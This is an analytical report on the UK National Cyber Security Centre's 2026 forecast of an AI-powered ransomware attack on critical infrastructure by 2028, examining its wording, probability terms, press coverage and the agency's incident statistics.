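# The UK cyber agency's warning of an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure by 2028

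## What the National Cyber Security Centre warned of

On 3 November 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), launched the agency's Annual Review 2026, *The State of the Cyber Nation*. The review covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026, but a forecast in it made the headlines. In *NCSC annual review*, Constantin (2026) reported that the NCSC judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure (CNI). Malware is malicious software, and ransomware is malware that locks or steals an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment. CNI means the systems and services whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as power, water, health and finance.

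A single attack would fulfil the forecast. The NCSC named no attacker and did not predict that the attack would cut off anyone's water or electricity. "AI-powered malware" can mean malicious code written with an AI model's help, code that calls an AI model while it runs, or an attack run by an AI agent, which is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. On the loosest meaning, the forecast would be hard to get wrong, because programmers now routinely use AI and criminals write software much as other people do. The forecast is much bolder if it means an attack that an AI agent runs from start to finish.

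### The agency and its powers

The NCSC is the defensive arm of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The review marks the agency's tenth year, according to the review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026). In *NCSC CEO’s speech to mark the launch of the NCSC Annual Review*, Horne (2024) said the agency's mission was to make the UK "the safest place to live and work online". POST, which briefs Parliament on science and technology, describes the NCSC as leading the country's defence against hostile states, criminals, politically driven "hacktivists" and insiders.

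The agency leads the defence but cannot give orders to the organisations it helps defend. Jarnecki, a research fellow at the defence think tank RUSI, wrote of its "limited mandate" when the previous year's review came out. He listed its work as technical guidance, research into which measures help, a programme of defensive services, and the promotion of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate showing that an organisation has basic security controls. The Security of Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 legally oblige operators of certain essential services to manage their security risks, and sector regulators enforce them. POST noted that a bill to reform and extend those regulations was still before the House of Commons in May 2026.

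When Horne tells a company to replace its old computers, the company can ignore the advice unless its regulator intervenes. The agency can warn, advise and help in an emergency, but it has to persuade people to do the rest. This partly explains why Horne aimed so much of the speech at company boards.

### The terms of the warning

Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives hospitals, electricity, water and finance as examples of critical national infrastructure (CNI). The government's list has thirteen long-standing sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. Ministers added data centres in September 2024. Within these sectors, only facilities, systems and networks whose loss would do major damage to essential services or national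 security count as CNI, such as the control room of the electricity grid. A corner shop does not qualify, although food is on the list.

In a ransomware attack on a hospital, staff might find that they cannot open patient records and that a note on the screen demands payment for the key to unlock them. To do this, an attacker often uses a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner never meant to allow. A door-entry panel that still opens with the factory code has a vulnerability. A patch is an update from the maker that removes a vulnerability. It protects only those who install it, and a factory or hospital may delay that for months because the update requires a shutdown or might break something else.

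A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the maker has a patch for it. Legacy technology is hardware or software still in use although its maker no longer supports it or nobody can keep it secure. An example is a hospital scanner that runs only on a version of Windows for which Microsoft has stopped issuing updates. Flaws discovered in such a machine may never be patched.

Operational technology (OT) means computers that control physical processes. Horne's examples included electricity switching, sluice gates at water facilities, dams, manufacturing lines, and heating and refrigeration controls, according to *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He mentioned refrigeration because in October 2026 hackers had turned up the temperature in the fridges of several French supermarkets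 and thawed the food. Horne said the attackers got in because the refrigeration systems were old, no longer received updates, and were connected directly to the internet with default passwords. Fridges elsewhere in Europe, including the UK, were also affected, and NCSC staff worked "through the night" to reach organisations with the same equipment.

Horne said explicitly that this was not an AI attack. The episode supports what he said about neglected equipment and shows that attackers can do physical damage without AI, but it is not evidence for the forecast about AI-powered malware.

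### Horne's argument

*Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) opened with a scene from the film *Sliding Doors*, in which the course of a woman's life depends on whether she catches an underground train. Horne used the scene to introduce the choices that organisations still have time to make.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) sets out Horne's reasoning, based on an advance text. Horne began by denying that AI had "invented new ways to attack us". He said the danger lies in vulnerabilities that organisations have tolerated for too long, which people with AI can now find and exploit on a scale that was previously out of reach. As evidence, he said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of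 an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month.

Horne blamed the large number of flaws on underspending. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," he said, meaning that organisations had kept systems running past the end of their supported life and delayed upgrades in the name of "cost efficiency". In the review, the NCSC wrote of "years of technical debt", a term for the work that piles up when an organisation keeps choosing the quick or cheap option and puts off the proper repair. The agency added that even hackers with links to states often get in through internet-facing applications with flaws for which a patch already exists. Horne assumed in the speech that British organisations are this neglectful, which surveys and audits would have to test.

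He also warned the leaders of organisations that if they do nothing, they will one day have to explain to their investors, customers and employees why "food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on, businesses have gone under". He said they should therefore spend on security now. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, backed him, calling cybersecurity part of the country's front line.

The phrase about long-tolerated vulnerabilities covers two kinds of flaw. Some are publicly known and have a patch that an organisation has not installed. That is neglect, and the charge of "tech on the cheap" fits it well. Others sat unnoticed for years in widely used code until an AI model, or a person using one, found them. ABC News reported that, the week before the launch, governments and companies were rushing out security updates after AI-assisted researchers found two critical flaws in a programming language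 behind 70% of the world's websites. A firm that had paid for every upgrade on time would still have had those flaws. Many of the thousand Linux patches probably fix flaws of this second kind, so they are good evidence that people are finding flaws faster but poor evidence that British boards have spent too little. Investment cannot protect a firm from a flaw nobody has found, but it still matters because a well-run firm will install a new patch quickly, while a firm with legacy technology may have no patch to install.

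The other weak point is the step from finding flaws to exploiting them. Martin noted that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in discoveries. The same tools also help defenders, and Horne said that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". The NCSC expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can monitor and change them, though it warned that "this advantage is not a given". The alarming part of the speech therefore depends on whether attackers exploit flaws before organisations fix them, and Horne expects many organisations to be too slow. That fear is reasonable for organisations with a lot of legacy technology, but it was still mostly a prediction when he spoke.

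### Three claims with different dates

Press reports tended to merge three statements that the NCSC made separately. They differ in who acts, what happens and how soon.

The ransomware forecast concerns one kind of attack on one kind of target, and its date is inexact. EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives the date as "before 2028", about fourteen months after the speech. Other outlets wrote of the next two years, which would run to November 2028, and "by 2028" could be read loosely to mean the end of that year.

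The NCSC's claim about states is broader. The agency wrote that it is highly likely that by 2028 China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals", as quoted by Constantin. This claim isn't limited to ransomware or British targets, so espionage against a third country would count. The agency attached a probability to this claim too, but Martin and ABC News both left it out and said that China and Russia "will" do it.

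Horne also said, of China alone, that it "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against British infrastructure and other strategic targets, according to *Britain should expect AI cyberattack in next two years, NCSC says*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. He was assessing China's current intent and ability rather than forecasting an attack, and he gave no date for one. China, Russia and Iran have repeatedly denied such accusations.

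The most immediate warning is that the UK faces a "real prospect" of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents within months. This covers any kind of incident at any organisation, so a wave of thefts from small firms would fulfil it even if no power station or hospital were harmed. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, gave a similar warning in June 2026, when it said the timeline for AI's effect on attack and defence was months, not years. "Real prospect" is vaguer than "highly likely", which British intelligence analysts use for a chance of roughly 80 to 90 percent. Horne gave no such figure for the coming months, and did not specify how many incidents would count as unprecedented, beyond the number having to exceed the existing record.

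An earlier forecast with the same end date adds to the confusion. In a lecture at RUSI in June 2026, Horne said that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in legacy technology "at scale" across CNI. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the probability as "likely", but according to EconoTimes, the government gave the NCSC's view as "highly likely" in a parliamentary answer of 8 July. The June forecast does not require ransomware, but "at scale" means many attacks, whereas a single attack would fulfil the November forecast.

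### How the headlines changed the forecast

*The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) changed the forecast most. Its opening line said UK infrastructure was "likely to fall victim to repeated AI-powered cyber attacks" within two years, "probably from Russia, China, and other hostile nation states". This turns one attack into several, omits ransomware, and takes the culprits from the claim about states. There is some reason to suspect states, since Horne had linked about three quarters of attacks on CNI to them in June. But that figure covers attacks of all kinds, criminals seeking money carry out much of the ransomware, and the ransomware forecast names no attacker.

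Woollacott also reported that the NCSC claimed the use of AI inside critical infrastructure had given attackers more targets. That may well be a real problem, but it differs from the one Horne described, which concerned attackers' use of AI and old flaws in defenders' systems.

Other outlets mostly misstated how certain the forecast was. ABC News put "will face AI cyberattacks" in its headline, but the Associated Press story below it began with "will likely face" and mentioned ransomware only as something the attacks "could include". The Jerusalem Post wrote that the UK "must expect" an attack, though it kept the attack singular and gave the forecast correctly further down. Euronews' *UK likely to face AI-powered cyberattacks by 2028, cyber chief warns* (2026) also turns one attack into several, and it understates the odds, since "likely" means a lower probability than "highly likely" on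 the analysts' scale.

Reporters can be partly excused, because the agency's own press notice, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), had a headline about the UK "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline used the plural "attacks" and did not mention ransomware or give a probability. If criminals attacked a single water company in 2028 with ransomware written with an AI model's help, the review's forecast would be right but the headline would still be wrong.

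## How firm the 2028 forecast is as an intelligence judgement

"Highly likely" has an official meaning in British intelligence. Analysts choose their probability terms from the Probability Yardstick, a fixed list that divides the range from impossible to certain into seven bands. Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, developed the original in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and analysts across government now use an updated version. The bands below come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), and the examples come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

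| Term | Approximate chance | NCSC judgement about AI, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | (none) |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | Attackers develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same |
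| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% | AI brings a technical surprise |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | AI tools for breaking into systems spread to more states and other groups |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% | AI makes parts of a break-in more effective |

Analysts prefer words because most of their judgements don't come from numerical data, and a figure like 83% would suggest a precision they lack. The NCSC has therefore not put the chance of an AI-powered ransomware attack at 85%, which is only the midpoint of the band and convenient for calculations. Even so, if its analysts use the term properly, one or two in every ten of their "highly likely" judgements should turn out wrong, so a single miss in 2028 would not prove that they are poor forecasters.

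In his speech, Horne used the phrase "real prospect", which is not on the list of standard probability terms. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025), issued by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts who use other terms should explain what they mean by them. The standards apply to all intelligence assessments but not to speeches, so Horne could choose his own words.

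### What the judgement rests on

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, and consults government, companies and foreign partners. It does not have a long enough record of AI-powered ransomware attacks on British infrastructure to calculate how often they happen. The government has the same difficulty with other deliberate threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, officials use extensive data and modelling to estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents, but for terrorism and cyber attacks they weigh attackers' intentions against their capabilities and then choose a band on the yardstick.

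Outsiders can check the open part of this material but not the classified part. The team might hold intercepted messages in which a ransomware gang discusses its new coding assistant, or a confidential report from a company that found such a tool on its network. It might instead have reasoned only from public facts. The two cases would deserve different amounts of trust, but readers cannot tell which applies from the words "highly likely". Analysts are supposed to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment for audit, including evidence that contradicts the judgement, but that does not help a water company decide how much to spend.

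Analysts can also attach an official confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which describes how sound and stable the basis for the probability is. They consider the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst could judge an attack 85% likely with low confidence, meaning that next month's news might well move the figure to 60%. The NCSC gave no confidence ratings in its public assessment of May 2025, and neither Constantin nor Martin reports one for the 2028 forecast. A forecast about AI two years ahead seems unlikely to score well for stability, since the agency itself wrote in 2025 that the subject was "changing fast".

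The NCSC both assesses the threat and campaigns for organisations to spend more on security, so it has a possible motive to make its forecasts alarming. Analysts must not shape an assessment to suit a policy, and nothing public suggests that they did so here. The agency's qualifications count somewhat against the suspicion, because they make the forecast less alarming.

### Three loose terms

PHIA's standards call for judgements that evidence could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. The 2028 forecast has all three, but its hypothesis and timeframe are imprecise.

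The three possible meanings of "AI-powered malware" cover attacks that differ in how hard they are to carry out and how easily anyone could tell that AI was involved. Code that a criminal wrote with an AI model's help may look like any other code, so investigators might need the criminal's computer or chat records to prove AI was used. Malware that calls a model while it runs has to contact an outside service or carry a model with it, and either can leave traces. Speed or odd mistakes might reveal an attack that an AI agent runs from start to finish, but a skilled person with good scripts can also work fast.

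The NCSC's expectations fit the looser meanings better. It wrote in the review's AI chapter that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work. Constantin reports that the agency thinks it "almost certain" that AI will act as a force multiplier. Constantin also reports that most successful attacks in the review's year still relied on familiar methods. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) adds that the NCSC expects attackers mainly to speed up and expand what they already do, and to keep people in charge of attacks rather than hand them over entirely to autonomous systems.

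In May 2025 the NCSC also expected that only the most capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. Most other groups would adapt commercial or freely available models, and novices would improve from a low base. If the NCSC meant a ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent, it would be calling "highly likely" a use of AI that it does not expect to be normal. It more probably meant that AI would do a noticeable part of the work on the malware.

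The word "used" is also open to interpretation. Suppose a gang gets AI-written ransomware onto a water company's billing computers, but staff restore the files from backups and the water supply is never interrupted. Most people would say that attackers had used the malware in an attack on critical infrastructure, although a strict reader might object that billing is not the critical part. An attack that security staff stop before it locks any files might count too. The NCSC gave no probability for the "lights aren't on" scenario in Horne's speech, which would also require the malware to reach systems the service depends on and the operator to fail to work around the damage.

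The deadline is also ambiguous. "By 2028" could mean the start of that year, about 14 months after the launch, or the end, about 26 months after it. The later date fits the agency's usage better. The headline of the NCSC's press notice includes "within two years", a period that extends past the start of 2028, and the agency's formal assessment of the subject, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers projections "to 2028".

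### What the readings do to the odds

Some simple sums show how much these choices matter. They are illustrations, and the inputs are not NCSC figures.

If the chance of at least one qualifying attack is 85%, the chance of none is 15%. If the chance of an attack is also the same every month, *p*, then the chance of no attack in *n* months is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 15% gives a monthly chance of about 7% over the 26 months to the end of 2028, or about 13% over the 14 months to the start of 2028. A reader who assumes the earlier deadline therefore attributes to the NCSC an estimate of monthly risk nearly twice as high. The real rate probably isn't constant. If AI tools keep improving and spreading, the monthly chance would start below the average and end above it.

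The second calculation concerns the meaning of "AI-powered". If criminals carry out 20 ransomware attacks on British critical infrastructure in the period, and each has the same independent chance *q* of involving AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰. This reaches 85% when *q* is only about 9%, or slightly under two attacks in 20. With five attacks, *q* would have to be about 32%.

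The forecast's probability also depends on how "AI-powered" is defined. If it includes attacks by gangs that write code with an AI model's help, and a quarter of ransomware gangs do so, the chance of at least one such attack among the 20 is 99.7%. A quarter seems a modest guess, given how many ordinary programmers use AI. If the attack must be run from start to finish by an AI agent, and one in a hundred is, the chance is about 18%. With the same 20 attacks, the forecast could therefore be "almost certain" on the loosest definition and "highly unlikely" on the strictest.

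Assuming that the attacks are independent makes these numbers look more favourable than they should. Ransomware groups often rent their software to others, so a few tools can account for many attacks. In the extreme case, one gang carries out all 20 with one program, and either all of them involve AI or none do. The chance of at least one AI attack is then the chance that this gang uses AI, which would have to be 85%. The required chance per attack lies between 9% and 85%, probably nearer 9%, since several groups compete in this market.

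### The agency's earlier forecasts about AI

The NCSC has made public judgements about AI for almost three years. In January 2024 it published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead. Its best-known judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them*, written after the 2025 assessment, credits the agency with getting many of its predictions right. The NCSC was surely right about the direction, since attackers did take up AI. But nobody can say how much of any rise in attacks AI caused, because attack counts do not show what the attackers used.

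The May 2025 assessment offers more to check. Its most successful judgement was that the biggest development would "highly likely" come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The discovery half of that has happened. The very large batches of fixes that Horne described in his speech suggest that people are using AI to find flaws at a remarkable rate. The analysts also expected attackers to improve known techniques rather than invent new ones, and Horne still said much the same in November 2026.

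The other half is unsettled. The NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known flaws by 2027 and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. It also expected the time between a flaw's announcement and its exploitation, already down to days, to shrink further. When the 2026 review came out, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with discovery. Unless "by 2027" means the start of that year, there is still time for this judgement to prove correct, but it was the boldest of the "almost certain" ones and so far has the least support.

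The NCSC's forecast on automation was too cautious. The agency called the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and wrote that skilled people would "need to remain in the loop". AI models have since completed long simulated attacks with little or no human help. In early December 2026 the agency published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The forecast did allow for this possibility, since "unlikely" means a 25 to 35% chance, which was high enough to justify preparing for such attacks. The forecast also concerned advanced attacks, and success in a test network does not show that criminals can do the same against a well-defended company.

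This record earns the 2028 forecast less credit than a list of successes would suggest, because several of the judgements were close to safe bets. It was easy to predict in 2025 that AI would "continue" to make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and PHIA's standards warn against judgements that are truisms. On the harder question of how soon AI could do the work alone, the analysts expected slower progress than occurred. If they have made the same mistake again, the danger in 2028 will be greater than they think. But they have so far overestimated how many more known flaws attackers would exploit, so there is no simple correction to apply to a forecast that depends on both what AI can do and what criminals choose to do with it.

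The joint alert of June 2026, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), barely belongs in this record because it contains almost nothing that anyone could score. Six agency heads, including Horne, wrote that the most advanced AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. They used no yardstick terms and named no event whose absence would prove them wrong. The alert was a clear call to action for company leaders, with a list of measures that its signatories admitted were "not new".

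The six signatures do not amount to six separate opinions. The agencies describe their partnership as "deep and transparent" and share intelligence about threats, so they may well have been looking at the same evidence. Their agreement does show that agencies outside Britain share Horne's sense of urgency.

### From June to November

The closest precedent for the forecast is Horne's RUSI lecture of 17 June 2026. RUSI's summary and the NCSC's press release, which Security On Screen's *NCSC CEO* reproduced, both used the word "likely", but Horne was more definite. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes him as calling it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in the country's ageing critical systems. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) and Infosecurity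 Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) also have "highly likely".

On the yardstick, one phrase means 55 to 75% and the other means 80 to 90%. The press release was probably loosely drafted. It also contained the words "at scale", which are missing from ITPro's quotation. The NCSC had kept the same probability and year but changed the event it was forecasting. Anyone who compared the release with the November review, however, would conclude that the NCSC had raised its estimate over the summer.

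The spoken forecast in June covered any use of AI against known flaws in old equipment, whatever the purpose, so a spy who did this once at a power company would have fulfilled it. The November forecast covered a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware. It is narrower because it requires ransomware, but wider because it does not require old equipment or a known flaw. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password and then releases AI-written ransomware would fulfil the November forecast but not the June one.

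The November and June events only partly overlap, so putting both in the same probability band does not imply that the NCSC had grown more confident since June, or that it thought that if any AI attacks occurred, at least one would almost certainly be ransomware. One or the other would follow if the November event fell wholly inside the June one, because it could then be no more probable than the June event.

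Martin and O'Sullivan report no reason for the switch, although under PHIA's standards analysts should say how a key judgement differs from earlier ones. Officials cited the surge of newly found flaws to Martin as evidence that AI was already affecting cyber security. That explains greater urgency but not the focus on ransomware. The switch makes the forecast easier to check, because a ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, while a spy tries to stay hidden for years.

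### Opinion outside the agency

Outside experts have mostly discussed which way the threat is heading, and those whom reporters quoted gave no probabilities. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at Surrey University, told The Guardian, in remarks that EconoTimes repeated, that advanced AI could help defenders find and fix their flaws, but that if they lacked access to it, "the bad guys will beat them to it". His remarks are consistent with the NCSC's forecast proving right or wrong, depending on who gets the tools first.

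Security companies were more enthusiastic. After the June lecture, Graeme Stewart of Check Point Software told Infosecurity Magazine that 2028 was "not a distant horizon but the next product cycle". James Neilson of OPSWAT told ITPro that the danger to infrastructure was far greater than most businesses realised. Both firms sell protection against such attacks, and neither man offered evidence specific to AI-powered ransomware, so their support does little to strengthen the agency's forecast.

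The strongest reason to doubt the forecast is that exploitation has not visibly risen. If AI had already made old flaws much easier to use, one might expect to see a rise by now, particularly as the Five Eyes agencies had been talking of "months" since June. Officials reply that the change is accelerating and that discovery of flaws comes before exploitation. That is plausible, because an attacker needs time to turn a flaw into a working method and find a target, but the same reply could excuse any delay. The objection has limited force against the ransomware forecast, because a single attack would fulfil it and could happen without visibly changing the totals.

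### What would count for or against it

The clearest confirmation of the forecast would be if investigators publicly reported that ransomware on a British infrastructure operator's systems contained code written by an AI model, or called one while it ran. Police might get the proof by seizing a gang's server with its chat records still on it. A finding that the criminals had only used a chatbot to polish their ransom note should not count, because the note is not malware. Evidence that an AI agent had chosen the route through the network and released the ransomware itself would confirm even the strictest reading of the forecast.

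If 2027 passes without a qualifying attack, expectations should already fall. On the constant-rate illustration with a deadline at the end of 2028, 12 months without an attack would cut the chance of one by the deadline from 85% ("highly likely") to about 64% ("likely"), with 14 months left. The fall should be smaller if the monthly risk is rising. The lack of a reported case is evidence only if investigators would have noticed the use of AI. Twenty attacks in which specialists looked for signs of AI and found none would be strong evidence against the forecast, but the same number would be hardly any evidence if the victims had paid the ransom and published nothing. The forecast could also fail without the NCSC having been wrong about AI, if ransomware attacks on infrastructure became rare because the police broke up the main gangs.

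We would learn more about the NCSC's judgement if the predicted attack did not happen than if it did. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 40%, against the NCSC's 85%. An attack would roughly double the odds that the NCSC had the better estimate, because it gave the event about twice the sceptic's probability. If there were no attack, those odds would fall to a quarter of their earlier level, because the NCSC had allowed only a 15% chance of that and the sceptic 60%. The comparison works only if both sides mean the same event. The NCSC could ensure this by publishing now which kinds of AI-powered malware it would count and the date the forecast ends.

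## What ten years of incident records show

The NCSC's incident records are the obvious baseline for judging both the 2028 forecast and Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise". Although the agency opened in 2016, only the last five years of records allow much comparison, and even they contain a known change in data collection and an unexplained drop.

### How a report becomes a counted incident

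Councils can report suspicious network activity to the NCSC through an online form at any hour, and a duty officer will reply. In *Reporting to the NCSC*, the Local Government Association advises councils not to wait until they have confirmed an attack. A report may therefore describe only a suspected attack. Partner organisations also submit reports, so more than one report may concern the same attack.

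The NCSC's incident management team sorts the reports and decides which cases need its support. According to an NCSC guide for victims, the team prioritises networks of national significance. Its support is mostly advice, regular meetings and help dealing with the rest of government. The Local Government Association warns councils that NCSC staff are "highly unlikely" to come and repair their systems.

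The team also places each incident in one of six severity categories. Only the NCSC and law enforcement bodies such as the National Crime Agency (NCA) may assign a category. The table follows the definitions in the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*.

| Category | What it covers | Who leads the response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Lasting disruption of essential services, or harm to national security, with severe economic or social effects or deaths | Ministers and the Cabinet Office, with the NCSC coordinating the technical work |
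| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organisation or local government, or considerable risk to central government or essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organisation, or considerable risk to a large one or to local government | NCSC, NCA or a regional police unit |
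| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organisation, considerable risk to a medium-sized one, or early signs of activity against a large one or the government | Usually regional or local police |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual, or early signs of activity against a small or medium-sized organisation | Local police |

An incident is "nationally significant" if it falls in the top three categories. The category depends on the victim and how much harm the attack does or threatens, not on the attacker's methods. Ransomware that locks a small haulage firm's files belongs in category 5, while the same program at a large hospital trust would probably be in category 3.

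An attack can reach category 3 without doing any damage, because a "considerable risk" to essential services is enough. That seems sensible, since a spy with access to an electricity company's network is a serious problem. But careful analysts could disagree about when a risk becomes considerable, so the count depends partly on how strictly the team applies the definition. The team may also change an incident's category as it learns more.

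### The yearly figures

The NCSC replaced its three incident categories with the current six in 2018. By then it had responded to more than 800 "significant" incidents since October 2016, or at least 350 a year, according to Computer Weekly's *New cyber incident classification to boost UK response*. That is far more than the number of nationally significant incidents in any year in the table below. The older term probably covered a wider range of cases, so the difference doesn't show that Britain became safer.

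The NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) includes a comparison going back to the year to August 2022. The figures for 2025 come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025), and those for 2026 from Constantin.

| Year to 31 August | Reports | Incidents supported | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents | Highly significant (category 2) |
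|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,226 | 355 | 62 | 17% | 1 |
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% | 4 |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% | 18 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% | – |

The NCSC attributed the biggest jump in reports, from 1,226 to 2,005, to a change in how it collected data, and warned against comparing the later figure directly with earlier years. The jump is therefore not evidence of more attacks. Reports have since stayed between about 1,700 and 2,000 a year.

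The jump in nationally significant incidents in 2025 is harder to interpret. The team supported almost the same number of incidents as the year before, but nationally significant ones rose by 115 while less serious ones fell by 116. These totals fit two possible explanations equally well. The team may be able to handle only about 430 cases a year and have turned away lesser ones as serious attacks multiplied, or it may have begun to rate similar incidents more severely.

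Horne took the figures as a sign of growing danger. At the launch of the 2025 review he said that "over half" of the incidents the agency handled were nationally significant, although 204 out of 429 is slightly under half. He also pointed to a 50% rise in highly significant incidents, from 12 to 18. That rise alone is weak evidence of growing danger, because even if such incidents occurred independently and at a steady rate, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that two years with 30 incidents between them differed by at least six.

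The longer run of highly significant incidents is better evidence. Advania's *ncsc annual review 2025*, a short summary by an IT company, gives the counts as 1, 4, 12 and 18. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Category 2 also mostly requires actual serious impact, which leaves less room for judgement than "considerable risk" does. The worst attacks probably did become more common between 2022 and 2025, though the numbers are small and don't show whether AI was involved.

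### The fall from 204 to 80

In 2026 the number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, although reports rose by 6%. Constantin gives no reason for the fall, and Martin does not mention it. The fall is also hard to reconcile with what Horne said during the year.

In April 2026 he told the government's CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. He said the rate had held relatively steady since he first disclosed it the previous October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). Tabahriti's *UK must brace for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says* (2026), based on a copy of the speech, also reports that the agency "continues to handle" about four a week.

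At that rate, the NCSC would have had more than 130 such incidents between the start of September and the speech. Its total for the whole year was 80, which it would have passed in January. The two figures therefore conflict, whatever happened between the speech and the end of August.

Horne may have been repeating the previous year's average, since that year's 204 incidents work out at 3.9 a week and Infosecurity Magazine linked his April remark to that total. But this doesn't explain why he described the rate as steady.

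The agency may instead have downgraded many incidents after investigating them. To account for the whole gap, these downgrades would have to cover at least 40% of the incidents it had counted by April, and more if new ones kept arriving, which is a lot for routine corrections.

The NCSC may also have changed how it counts incidents. In 2024, attackers exploited two zero-days, one in Cisco equipment and one in Palo Alto Networks equipment, causing six nationally significant incidents. If the NCSC now counted all break-ins through one flaw as a single incident, those six would become two. It might also have raised the threshold for category 3. The number of supported incidents below category 3 rose from 225 to 257 in 2026, which is consistent with the team moving some cases down a category. But a real decline in serious attacks could produce the same pattern.

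The drop is too big to be ordinary year-to-year variation, but it doesn't establish a trend without an explanation from the NCSC. Anyone who cites the 204 as proof that the danger is growing has to explain why the fall to 80 doesn't show the opposite. The number of category 2 incidents in 2026 would help explain the drop. If it stayed near 18 while the total fell to 80, a change in the treatment of category 3 would be more likely.

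The uncertainty also affects Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. The highest annual count of nationally significant incidents is 204, and the largest annual increase is 115. A return to 204 in 2027 would be the largest increase yet, but not a record total. If the NCSC has changed its rules, neither comparison would mean much.

### Hostile states and critical infrastructure

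The NCSC gave a different figure in June 2026, when Horne said in a lecture at RUSI that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting CNI "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May 2026. RUSI reported that the NCSC believed about 75% of them, or roughly 150, had links to states.

Computer Weekly wrongly gave the period as January to May 2026. Two hundred attacks in five months would be 480 a year, more than double the real rate. Its headline and opening sentence also attributed all 200 attacks to hostile states, although the article gave the three-quarters share further down.

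The count is broader because it includes the "supporting ecosystem", which presumably covers suppliers, such as a company that provides software to hospitals, though the published accounts of the lecture do not define the term. Not all the incidents were severe. The year to May 2026 covers the last three months of the 2025 reporting year and the first nine of the 2026 one. Suppose every nationally significant incident in the 2026 reporting year fell within those nine months and affected infrastructure, and a quarter of the previous year's 204 fell within the earlier three months and did the same. The total would be only 131, so about 70 of the 200 incidents would still fall below the national threshold.

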